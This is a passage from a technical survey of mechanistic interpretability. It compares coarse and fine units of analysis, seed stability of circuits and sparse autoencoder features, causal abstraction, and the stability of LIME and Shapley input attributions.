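The subcomponents span multiple attention heads. In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, and researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, the kind Trott tracked across seeds. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head of that layer that had attended strongly to them. The same heads also attend back to punctuation and line breaks, through a different pairing of subcomponents. So the previous-token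 head has more than one function, and it shares the function it is named for with other heads.

The decomposition also shows how a small circuit can mislead. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586 after "lost". With only six subcomponents on, the probability rose to 0.895. These six suggested a simple explanation, in which one path carries femaleness forward from "princess" and another detects that a pronoun may follow the verb. But when some of the other subcomponents, chosen by the search, were left partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. For a circuit of 150 subcomponents, the probability under the same test was 0.443. The team suspects that many published circuits would fail a test like this.

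Their own decomposition has the same weakness on a larger scale. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and the altered ones was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. The team argues that perfect robustness is too strict a demand, because a search can add up tiny effects from many circuits that the model is hardly using. Even without an adversarial search, the model with only the subcomponents marked as important predicted about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training.

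Fine parts should also make precise edits possible. The team changed what one subcomponent writes to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and the team says it picked a favorable case.

### Whether a part that changes can be real

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model five times, using a different seed each time. They matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run, much as Bali and colleagues matched heads. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The runs therefore have something in common, but most subcomponents have no close counterpart in another run.

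This score is low partly because the similarity of two subcomponents is the similarity of the directions they read multiplied by the similarity of the directions they write. Matched separately, the directions scored 0.52 and 0.48, which multiply to about 0.25. The separate scores are fairer to compare with those of transcoders, whose features are also single directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer, scored 0.81. When the team trained them on the model's final predictions, as it had trained its own method, they scored only 0.44. Much of the gap in stability therefore seems to come from the training goal.

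The usual transcoders were more stable than the subcomponents but less faithful. With the same number of active parts, they distorted the model's predictions more. Training both methods on the final predictions removed the subcomponents' advantage, but the transcoders then did badly whenever the test conditions differed from those in training.

Supporters of coarse units see the seed results as strong evidence against fine units. They argue that if fine units were the model's real parts, a good method should find the same ones with every seed.

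One reply is that the problem is today's tools, not the aim of explaining models in fine units. Parameter decomposition can recover the mechanisms of small artificial networks in which researchers already know them. In real models, the methods are still imperfectly faithful, and Sharkey and colleagues list the methods' weak theoretical foundations as an open problem. SAE features also vary with the random seed. But inaccurate methods would disagree even if a model had real fine-grained units, so their disagreement doesn't show that such units don't exist.

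Bushnaq and colleagues instead reply that there may be no single correct list. They think there could be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to the model. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged can be split into a part that copies the horizontal coordinate and a part that copies the vertical one, but any other pair of directions at right angles works just as well. The weights give no reason to prefer one pair, though the data may. The team therefore regards agreement across seeds as desirable but less important than faithfulness.

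If the tools cause the disagreement between seeds, better tools should reduce it. If many decompositions are equally good, the disagreement could persist even with better tools, and researchers couldn't call any one subcomponent *the* mechanism behind a behavior. Fine units would still be useful, but researchers would have to rely on findings that every faithful decomposition supports. One such finding may be that several heads share the work of attending to the previous token. The seed comparison measured only the similarity of directions, so it doesn't show whether all five decompositions support this finding.

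## The case that the question should fix the unit

If several ways of dividing up a network are equally faithful, there may be no right one. Some researchers conclude that no unit is privileged and that an explanation can be judged only by how well it serves a particular purpose. For example, changing a fact that a model has learned may require knowing only which layer stores it, while explaining why the model gets a name wrong in one word order requires looking at the signals inside an attention head.

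Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team now works in roughly this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team picks a task that stands in for a concrete goal, starts with simple methods such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops complex ones only if those fail. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognizes when it is being tested, where the simple method of pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction worked better than complex methods.

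### What each unit is good for

Mueller and colleagues call units *mediators*, because the input influences the output through them. They judge mediators by faithfulness, *sparsity* (how little of the model the explanation uses), *generality* (how wide a range of inputs it covers) and *selectivity* (how little it includes besides the behavior in question). Coarse units tend to do better on generality, and fine ones on sparsity and selectivity.

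| Unit | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, attention block or MLP | Few enough to test them all, even with slow methods | Mixes many kinds of information |
| Attention head | Easy to list; shows how information moves between tokens | Usually has several functions; other heads may compensate for its loss |
| Neuron | Smallest built-in unit; easy to test one at a time | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
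| Set of neurons | Can capture a concept spread over several neurons | Too many possible sets to search; may still mix concepts |
| Subspace (the space that several directions span) | Can capture complex variables that don't line up with neurons | Requires a hypothesis and matched pairs of inputs; the search may learn something the model doesn't contain |
| Single direction, such as an SAE feature | Often easy to interpret; allows precise control | Infinitely many candidates; results depend on a separate training run |
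| Non-linear unit | Can capture concepts that no direction represents | Few studies so far |

Some of these drawbacks are severe. The number of possible sets of neurons in just one MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 925 digits. Layers have a different problem. All the model's information about the input passes through each layer's output, so replacing that whole output with its value from another prompt has the same effect as changing the prompt. The result would be the same at any layer, so it can't show which layer matters.

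How much a drawback matters depends on the goal. For explaining a behavior in terms people can follow, the survey recommends starting with directions, because they are selective and relatively easy to interpret. A subspace is more useful for testing a specific hypothesis, since the analyst already knows what to look for. A layer may be enough for editing a model, because the edit can work even if nobody understands how the layer stores the information.

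These recommendations come from reviewing many separate studies, not from comparing all the units on the same tasks. Mueller and colleagues also note that researchers seldom measure selectivity, and that it isn't clear whether anyone can reliably measure how understandable a unit is.

### Testing a program against a network

*Causal abstraction* is a more exact way to choose the unit based on the question. The analyst writes a short program that might describe how the network solves a task, then looks for a part of the network, of any size, that corresponds to each variable.

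Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed program has two intermediate variables:

- S = x + y
- w = z
- output = S + w

The hypothesis is that one location in the network, L₁, holds S and another, L₂, holds w. To test L₁, the analyst swaps S between two inputs in both the program and the network:

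1. Run the program on (4, 5, 6) and record S, which is 9.
2. Run the program on (1, 2, 3), but replace S with 9. The output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and store its activations at L₁.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but insert the stored activations at L₁. If L₁ plays the role of S, the network should also output 12.

If the hypothesis were wrong, the output would usually be a different number. If the network did not use L₁, the output would still be 6. If L₁ held only x, it would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L₁ held the sum of all three numbers, it would be 15. The swap is a form of patching, but the program predicts the exact output rather than just a change.

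The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, and if the same holds for w and L₂. Even with single digits there are a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample. They report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the program and network agree.

Geiger and colleagues looked for L₁ and L₂ among groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended the search to directions that combine many neurons. The right program can also vary with depth. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several programs on a copy of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. In layers 1 to 4, programs that keep the three numbers separate fit best, which suggests that the model had not yet begun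 to add them.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a precise question can have many answers that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by listing the possible explanations of networks small enough to search almost completely. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

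The team first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

The same neuron can be interpreted as different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the analyst counts anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 0.75. Combinations of such choices gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

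The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The team listed 56 such formulas and tested two of them on this network. They matched the formulas' variables to neurons, and 159 of these matches passed every swap test, including at least one for each formula.

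Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they answer the same question and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about the algorithm or its location. A layer-level and a neuron-level account of the same network would not be incompatible by this definition.

The team then trained many more networks, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The circuit-first counts are too low because the team searched only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

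Real models differ from these networks in ways that could reduce the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number fell, although it did not fall significantly further beyond four functions. Language models learn far more tasks than that. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

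The tests may also be too lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs by itself, even if the parts left out also mattered in the full network. The team suggests that requiring a causal reason for leaving parts out could reduce the number of circuits that pass. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the choice to one.

A shortage of data can't explain these results, because XOR has only four possible inputs. If a method picked one of the 85 perfect circuits at random in each run, two runs would agree about once in 85 times. More data removes sampling noise but not this kind of instability. A method with a fixed rule for breaking ties would return the same circuit every time, but the choice would still be arbitrary.

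This is also a problem for the view that the question should fix the unit, since here an exact question left thousands of options. A weaker view still works, which is that the question determines which differences matter. All 85 circuits are equally good for predicting the network's output, but they may not be equally good for someone who plans to remove a neuron, because that neuron may belong to only some of them.

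There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step. This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

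Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Among the questions whose answers the full group changed, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. However, activations from an unrelated question also weakened the original answer, so part of the effect is general disruption, and the neurons don't necessarily represent Simba.

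### Whether a purpose can excuse any explanation

The most serious objection to this view is that it can be used to defend any explanation. If an explanation fails one test, its defender can name another purpose that it serves. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, criticizes judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure. Success on such a measure may have little to do with understanding. For example, retraining all of a model's parameters may change its behavior effectively without showing where the behavior came from.

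Freedom to choose the units can even make the swap test impossible to fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for analysts who can transform the activations in any reversible way before swapping them. Under fairly weak assumptions, some such transformation will align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.

The team also trained such transformations on Pythia models, using the task of naming who receives an object. The program they tested uses the order of the names to pick the recipient. It perfectly matched models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the transformation must have supplied the ability to do the task.

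In reply, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) agree in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee may need a very precise one. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's post *Dmitry's Koan*, which holds that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that the analyst must also choose how to measure precision. But once the analyst has made these choices, the explanation has to be falsifiable, and whether it passes a test depends on the network.

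They also require more than correct outputs. An explanation is *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose someone claims that the adding network first computes y + z and then adds x. This explanation gives the right total for every input, so it is behaviorally faithful. If the network computes x + y first, the explanation is not explanatorily faithful, and a swap test can show this.

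Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how the purpose determines the test. When the model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the model relies on the selected neurons.

A different claim is that the neurons carry the information that the answer is, say, Paris. To test this, Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, and the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried the answer. One could still claim that the model needs these neurons, but not that they explain why it chose Paris.

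The same approach helps with the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. A transformation they trained on one set of names did badly when tested on another, so it does not explain how the model handles names in general. A defender could then claim that it explains only the original names, so analysts need to state the purpose and the test before they see the result.

This reply excludes bad explanations but can leave more than one standing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by comparison with an idealized account of the model's internal computation. The XOR results suggest that several accounts can match a network's internal states equally well, at least in small networks.

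### Where the three views disagree

The choice between coarse units, fine units and units that depend on the question turns on four points:

1. *What grouping costs.* Supporters of coarse units expect grouping to remove mostly accidental detail. Supporters of fine units expect it to hide differences that affect the model's behavior, such as the different signals that one attention head receives. If the question fixes the unit, the loss matters only when the answer depends on what the grouping hides.
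2. *Whether unstable units are noise.* Units may change between runs because the method is unreliable, because the model really does work differently on different inputs, or because several explanations are equally good. These possibilities apply to SAE features as well as to circuits.
3. *Whether differing circuits compute different things.* Makou and colleagues report that circuits with different structures are interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale finds that the differing circuits in the GPT-2 small study are not. If they are interchangeable, a stable description of their shared function may be enough. If not, choosing one circuit means making a claim that the others contradict.
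4. *What safety claims require.* A coarse description might support a claim about what a model generally does, but a monitor has to be attached to a particular part. A claim that a model has no mechanism for deception is harder to support, because finding one harmless explanation of its behavior doesn't rule out a harmful one that fits equally well.

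## Whether grouping inputs makes attributions more stable

The effects of grouping are easiest to study in input attribution, because an analyst can freely merge pixels into regions, words into phrases, or table columns into themes. Each group then gets one score. If coarse units are more stable, scores for large groups should change less when someone reruns the analysis. Two widely used methods, LIME and Shapley values, hide parts of the input and record how the output changes.

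### Scoring inputs by removing them

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, describe how it works for images:

1. Divide the image into regions, called segments.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of segments hidden, for example by painting them black.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
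4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which segments were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Each segment's coefficient in the linear model is its score. LIME for images therefore always scores groups of pixels, which the analyst chooses beforehand. Because the copies are random, a new seed gives somewhat different scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when a given input joins. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the score of input i as

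φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. f(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in S, with the rest replaced by a baseline value or values from other data. C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets the same size as S. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none. Since the number of sets doubles with each extra input, methods such as KernelSHAP use a random sample of sets.

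The group version treats each group as one player, present or absent as a whole. A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. Suppose the output is 1 if inputs a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. Scored separately, each input gets 1/3. If a and b form a group, the group and c each get 1/2, so c's score rises by half even though neither c nor the model has changed.

### What a group score can hide

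Suppose a table contains readings from two sensors that always agree, and the correct output is twice their common value. A model could put all its weight on the first column, all on the second, or half on each. The three models fit the data equally well, so retraining could produce any of them. With a reading of 1 and a baseline of 0, their scores are:

| Weights | First column's score | Second column's score | Group total | Output if the second sensor fails and reads 0 |
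|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The separate scores depend on which model the training run produced, but the group total is always 2. Grouping removes an ambiguity, much like the basis ambiguity in SAE features, that doesn't affect the predictions as long as the sensors agree. If the second sensor fails, the three models give three different answers, which can't be seen from the group total.

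Changing how removed columns are replaced can also make attributions more stable, without grouping. Lin and colleagues built a similar case, with two classifiers that put the same weight on different copies of a duplicated column. When they replaced a removed column with a fixed value or random values from the data, the classifiers got different attribution scores. The difference almost disappeared when they used only values consistent with the remaining columns, even though each column was still scored separately.

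In other cases, grouping hides real effects. Suppose a credit model adds 5 points for a long employment record and subtracts 5 for a recent change of address. If the analyst groups the two as "personal history", the group gets a score of 0 in every run for an applicant with both. The applicant would have scored 5 points higher without the move, but the group gets the same score as one that the model ignores.

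Both group scores are perfectly stable, but the first leaves out a difference between models that behave alike on the data, and the second leaves out the only two things the model uses. An analyst who sees only the totals can't tell which has happened.

### Why fewer scores vary less

There is a mathematical argument that grouping should help. Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how far Shapley scores can move when the input changes slightly. If L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, and removed inputs get baseline values or random values from the data, then

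‖change in scores‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖change in input‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. With groups, the number of groups replaces d. In one experiment, the team divided images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, into 49 square patches. That lowers 2√d from 56 to 14. They add that the bound could be tighter still, because L may be smaller if the model only ever loses whole patches.

The fourfold improvement comes mainly from having fewer scores to combine. In the proof, the score of a pixel or a patch can change by at most 2L times the change in the input. The factor √d appears only when the proof combines the limits for d scores into one length. A patch's score therefore need not be any steadier than a pixel's. The bound also describes the worst case for a changed input, not the effect of a new seed.

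When only the random seed changes, grouping inputs should make LIME's attributions more stable. LIME estimates one coefficient per segment, so fewer segments leave fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of randomly perturbed copies. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using a classifier of scanned documents on invoices, budgets and forms. In one series of tests, they kept each block of text whole and cut the rest of the page into finer and finer grids. They measured stability by the rank correlation between runs with different random copies, which is 1 if both runs put the segments in the same order.

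They also measured faithfulness with an insertion test, which starts from a fully hidden page and restores the segments from the highest attribution score to the lowest. The sooner the model's confidence recovers, the higher the insertion score.

| Grid over the rest of the page | Stability across seeds | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.875 | 0.179 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.843 | 0.522 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.763 | 0.389 |
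| 20 × 10 | 0.688 | 0.304 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.615 | 0.266 |

Stability fell with each finer grid, as supporters of coarse units would predict. But the most stable grid had the worst insertion score, and a grid of intermediate size had the best. In a deletion test, which hides the highest-scoring segments first, the 10 × 10 grid did best and the 1 × 1 grid again did worst.

Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. When the text blocks were the only units, stability was 0.933 and the insertion score was 0.764, both higher than any others in the series. This setup leaves the rest of the page out of the explanation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unit size. Running the model on more random copies also made the scores more stable, so part of the instability of fine units comes from limited computation.

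Knab and colleagues instead kept the number of segments about the same and changed where the segments lay. They compared their own method, DSEG, with four older algorithms on 100 photographs. DSEG uses Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained to outline objects, while the older algorithms mostly group similar neighboring pixels. The team tuned all five to produce about 21 segments per image, so that none would benefit from having fewer. They then ran LIME 16 times on each image. The average standard deviation of a score was 0.010 with DSEG and between 0.011 and 0.012 with the others. The location of the segment borders therefore made little difference to seed stability when the number of segments was roughly constant.

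### Where the borders fall

The borders affected faithfulness more. When Knab and colleagues removed the segments that standard LIME had marked as important, the prediction changed for 72 of the 100 images when DSEG drew the segments, compared with 33 to 44 when the other algorithms did. Part of this gap may be due to size, because DSEG's explanations were somewhat less compact and removing a larger area is more likely to change a prediction.

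A stronger test needs a model whose workings are known. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built one by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of each color in an image of colored patches and picks the most common color, ignoring the background. Every pixel in a patch matters equally, so the team knew which pixels an attribution should highlight. They graded attributions with the F1 score, which is high only if an attribution covers most of the relevant pixels and few others.

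LIME's result depended on the segmentation algorithm. It fell short of the pass mark of 0.5 with one older algorithm, reached 0.5 but not 0.6 with another, and passed both marks with SAM. SAM is trained to outline objects, so it should easily find the patches, which were evenly colored shapes. A trained network may not use whole objects at all. In a separate experiment, the same team trained a network on images with relevant objects in the center and at the edge, and the network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge.

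The document study gives a practical example of a badly placed border. Many of the scans carry identification codes that are specific to one class of document, and classifiers often rely on these codes instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images. With text blocks as units, LIME gave the code the highest score in 15 of them. When they explained the same 15 predictions using segments from SLIC, which groups pixels by color and position, the code was in the top five segments in only five cases. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and the lowest was 71.

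SLIC merged the small code with the background around it, which diluted the code's score. It divided at least one page into 71 or more segments, so using many segments did not prevent this. Its explanations were fairly stable across seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.792, so someone checking only for stability would have had little reason to suspect that the explanations missed a shortcut.

The hand-built network also gives reason to doubt the insertion and deletion tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked several attribution methods by insertion score, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the true one. The correlation dropped to 0.02 when they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, as a trained network might to a page with black rectangles. For deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. So the insertion scores for documents and the deletion results for photographs are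 only weak evidence about which size of unit is most faithful.

### Rounding values instead of merging columns

An analyst can also coarsen an input without grouping it with others. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and then froze it. Patel sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people again. For comparison, Patel measured how much the attribution scores varied when only the random seed changed.

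The inputs' order of importance barely changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 in every setting, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. But KernelSHAP's score for age typically moved by between 2.4 and 59 times its seed noise. The highest ratio came from the coarsest setting, three bins of equal width, and was so large partly because KernelSHAP's noise was tiny. The median shift in that setting was 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability.

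Some of this shift is appropriate. Patel shows that, for KernelSHAP, rounding ages is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model's prediction for a person with the rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. The model's input changed, even though its yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people.

LIME's score for age changed by more than its seed noise in only two of the six settings. This doesn't necessarily count in LIME's favor, since LIME was about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP when Patel put both on a common scale.

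Rank correlation, the measure of stability in the document study, would not have reflected most of this change. The measure is adequate for a reader who wants a shortlist of important inputs, but not for one who has to tell an applicant how much age counted.

### When stability adds information

The stability discussed so far comes from leaving things out, but another kind tells us more about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) define precisely when an explanation of a single prediction is informative. They start with every model consistent with what is already known and keep only those that make the observed prediction. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows this set further in a way that limits what the remaining models could predict for a random sample of other cases.

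For example, suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs 10 at x = 3, and the explanation is that its slope there is 2. If we know the model is a straight line, its output at x = 5 must be 14. But if it could be any smooth curve, the slope could change immediately after x = 3, so the output at 5, or even at 3.01, could be anything.

Günther and colleagues prove this in general. Slopes are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if both the slope and its rate of change are limited. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. In the uninformative cases, adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

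Adding up the scores within a group can't solve this problem. Every model that matches the individual scores also matches their total, so the total can't rule out any model that the scores allow. Putting all the inputs in a single group is like explaining a prediction by saying "the whole model does it", because the group's Shapley value is just the prediction minus the baseline output.

A guarantee of local stability does rule out more models. Suppose we also learn that, within a distance of 1 from x = 3, the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The output at x = 3.5 must then be

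10 + 2 × 0.5 ± ½ × 1 × 0.5²

which is between 10.875 and 11.125. The slope alone allowed any value. The guarantee excludes every model that bends more sharply, and this makes the slope useful for predicting nearby outputs.

Here, an explanation is stable if it changes little between neighboring inputs while the model and method stay the same. Stability across random seeds does not show this, because even an uninformative score converges with enough samples. The guarantee must also hold for the whole neighborhood, because checking a few points could miss a sharp change between them. The theorems cover tabular data, and extending them to images and language models remains future work.

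*Soft stability* also describes how the model behaves around an explanation, but it is easier to measure. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with an explanation that selects part of the input, such as the patches of a photograph that are enough for a model to recognize a loggerhead turtle. In their example, revealing three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". The *stability rate* is the share of all the ways to reveal at most r more units that leave the prediction unchanged.

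An analyst can estimate the stability rate by trying random additions. By the paper's formula, 150 trials are enough to come within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence, regardless of the number of units. A high rate means that the model's prediction does not change easily, at least on partly hidden inputs. The rate can also distinguish between explanations that overlap heavily. In one example from Jin and colleagues, LIME and Shapley explanations selected much the same parts of an image but had very different stability rates.

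The stability rate isn't directly comparable between unit sizes. Revealing three more patches uncovers 1.5% of an image divided into 196 patches, but 19% of one divided into 16. An explanation that selects the whole input has a perfect rate because there is nothing left to add.

### An experiment on group size alone

None of these studies isolates the effect of group size on stability, faithfulness and informativeness together. The document study varied the size of the units but had no ground truth for which ones the model used. *AttributionLab* had this ground truth but compared segmentation algorithms, which differ in more than size.

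A better experiment could use the hand-built network that counts colors. The analyst would divide each image into 4, 16, 64 and 256 squares, with each grid splitting the squares of the one before. In the first set of images, every colored patch would exactly fill one or more of the largest squares, so no square in any grid would contain more than one color. In the second set, the largest squares would contain several colors. More pixels of one color make the network less likely to choose another, so some effects within a square would cancel out, as in the credit example.

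For each grid, the analyst would run LIME with many seeds and record how much the scores and their order changed. The analyst would test faithfulness by comparing the scores with the pixels known to be relevant, and informativeness by using the scores to predict how the output changes when one small area changes color. Hidden squares would take the true background color, so that the network never received an unfamiliar input.

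The experiment would need two computing budgets, one with the same number of copies for every grid and one with the number of copies proportional to the number of squares. If the scores for small squares became as stable as those for large squares under the second budget, the advantage of coarse units would come mostly from sampling. If the scores for large squares stayed more stable in the first set of images and predicted the color changes equally well, that would favor coarse units. In the second set, those scores could remain stable while their predictions got worse, and the grid size at which that began would show how coarsely an analyst could safely group the inputs.

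## Why sparse autoencoders learn different features from different seeds

In input attribution, the analyst chooses the units beforehand. An SAE learns its units, so a new seed can change the units as well as their scores.

### How an SAE finds features

An SAE takes a vector of the model's activations, h, and computes a longer vector, z, with one entry per SAE feature. It then tries to rebuild h from z:

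z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one SAE feature, and the corresponding entry of z is its activation. Training minimizes the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z)

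The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and α sets the size of the penalty. ReLU SAEs set negative entries of z to zero and use the sum of the activations as R (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries for each token, so they don't need a penalty.

The loss has many local minima, so a new seed, which changes the starting weights, can lead to different features. Researchers usually count features from two runs as the same if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. Few matches this close arise by chance. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature.

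### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They paired the features of two runs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other runs. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with similar numbers of active features.

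Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted the feature's activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Any single run therefore probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

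Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They paired features one to one and found an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model. This doesn't directly contradict the lower figures, because the average can be high even when many features fall below the cutoff. For example, the average would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45.

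They also adapt a theorem about when the features should be unique. Every run must find the same directions if no two combinations of k features produce the same activation vector, the data are combinations of k features, the examples are varied enough, and the SAE reconstructs them perfectly. In artificial data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking in real models, where nobody knows the right k and reconstruction is never perfect.

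More training data makes features more reproducible, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much data is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million.

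### What the unstable features are like

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates how reliably each feature recurs across 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A feature's *reappearance probability* is the fraction of the other 95 runs that contain a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This probability averaged about 0.75. About 52% of features were *stable*, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, recurring in at most 5%.

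The team then tested how much each group matters by setting its features to zero. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features barely changed the *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces, and had only a modest effect on the model's next-token predictions. Removing the stable features did much more damage on both measures, even though the unstable features removed were active more often in total.

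Unstable features mostly respond to how words look. One was automatically described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable features more often respond to how words function. One responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

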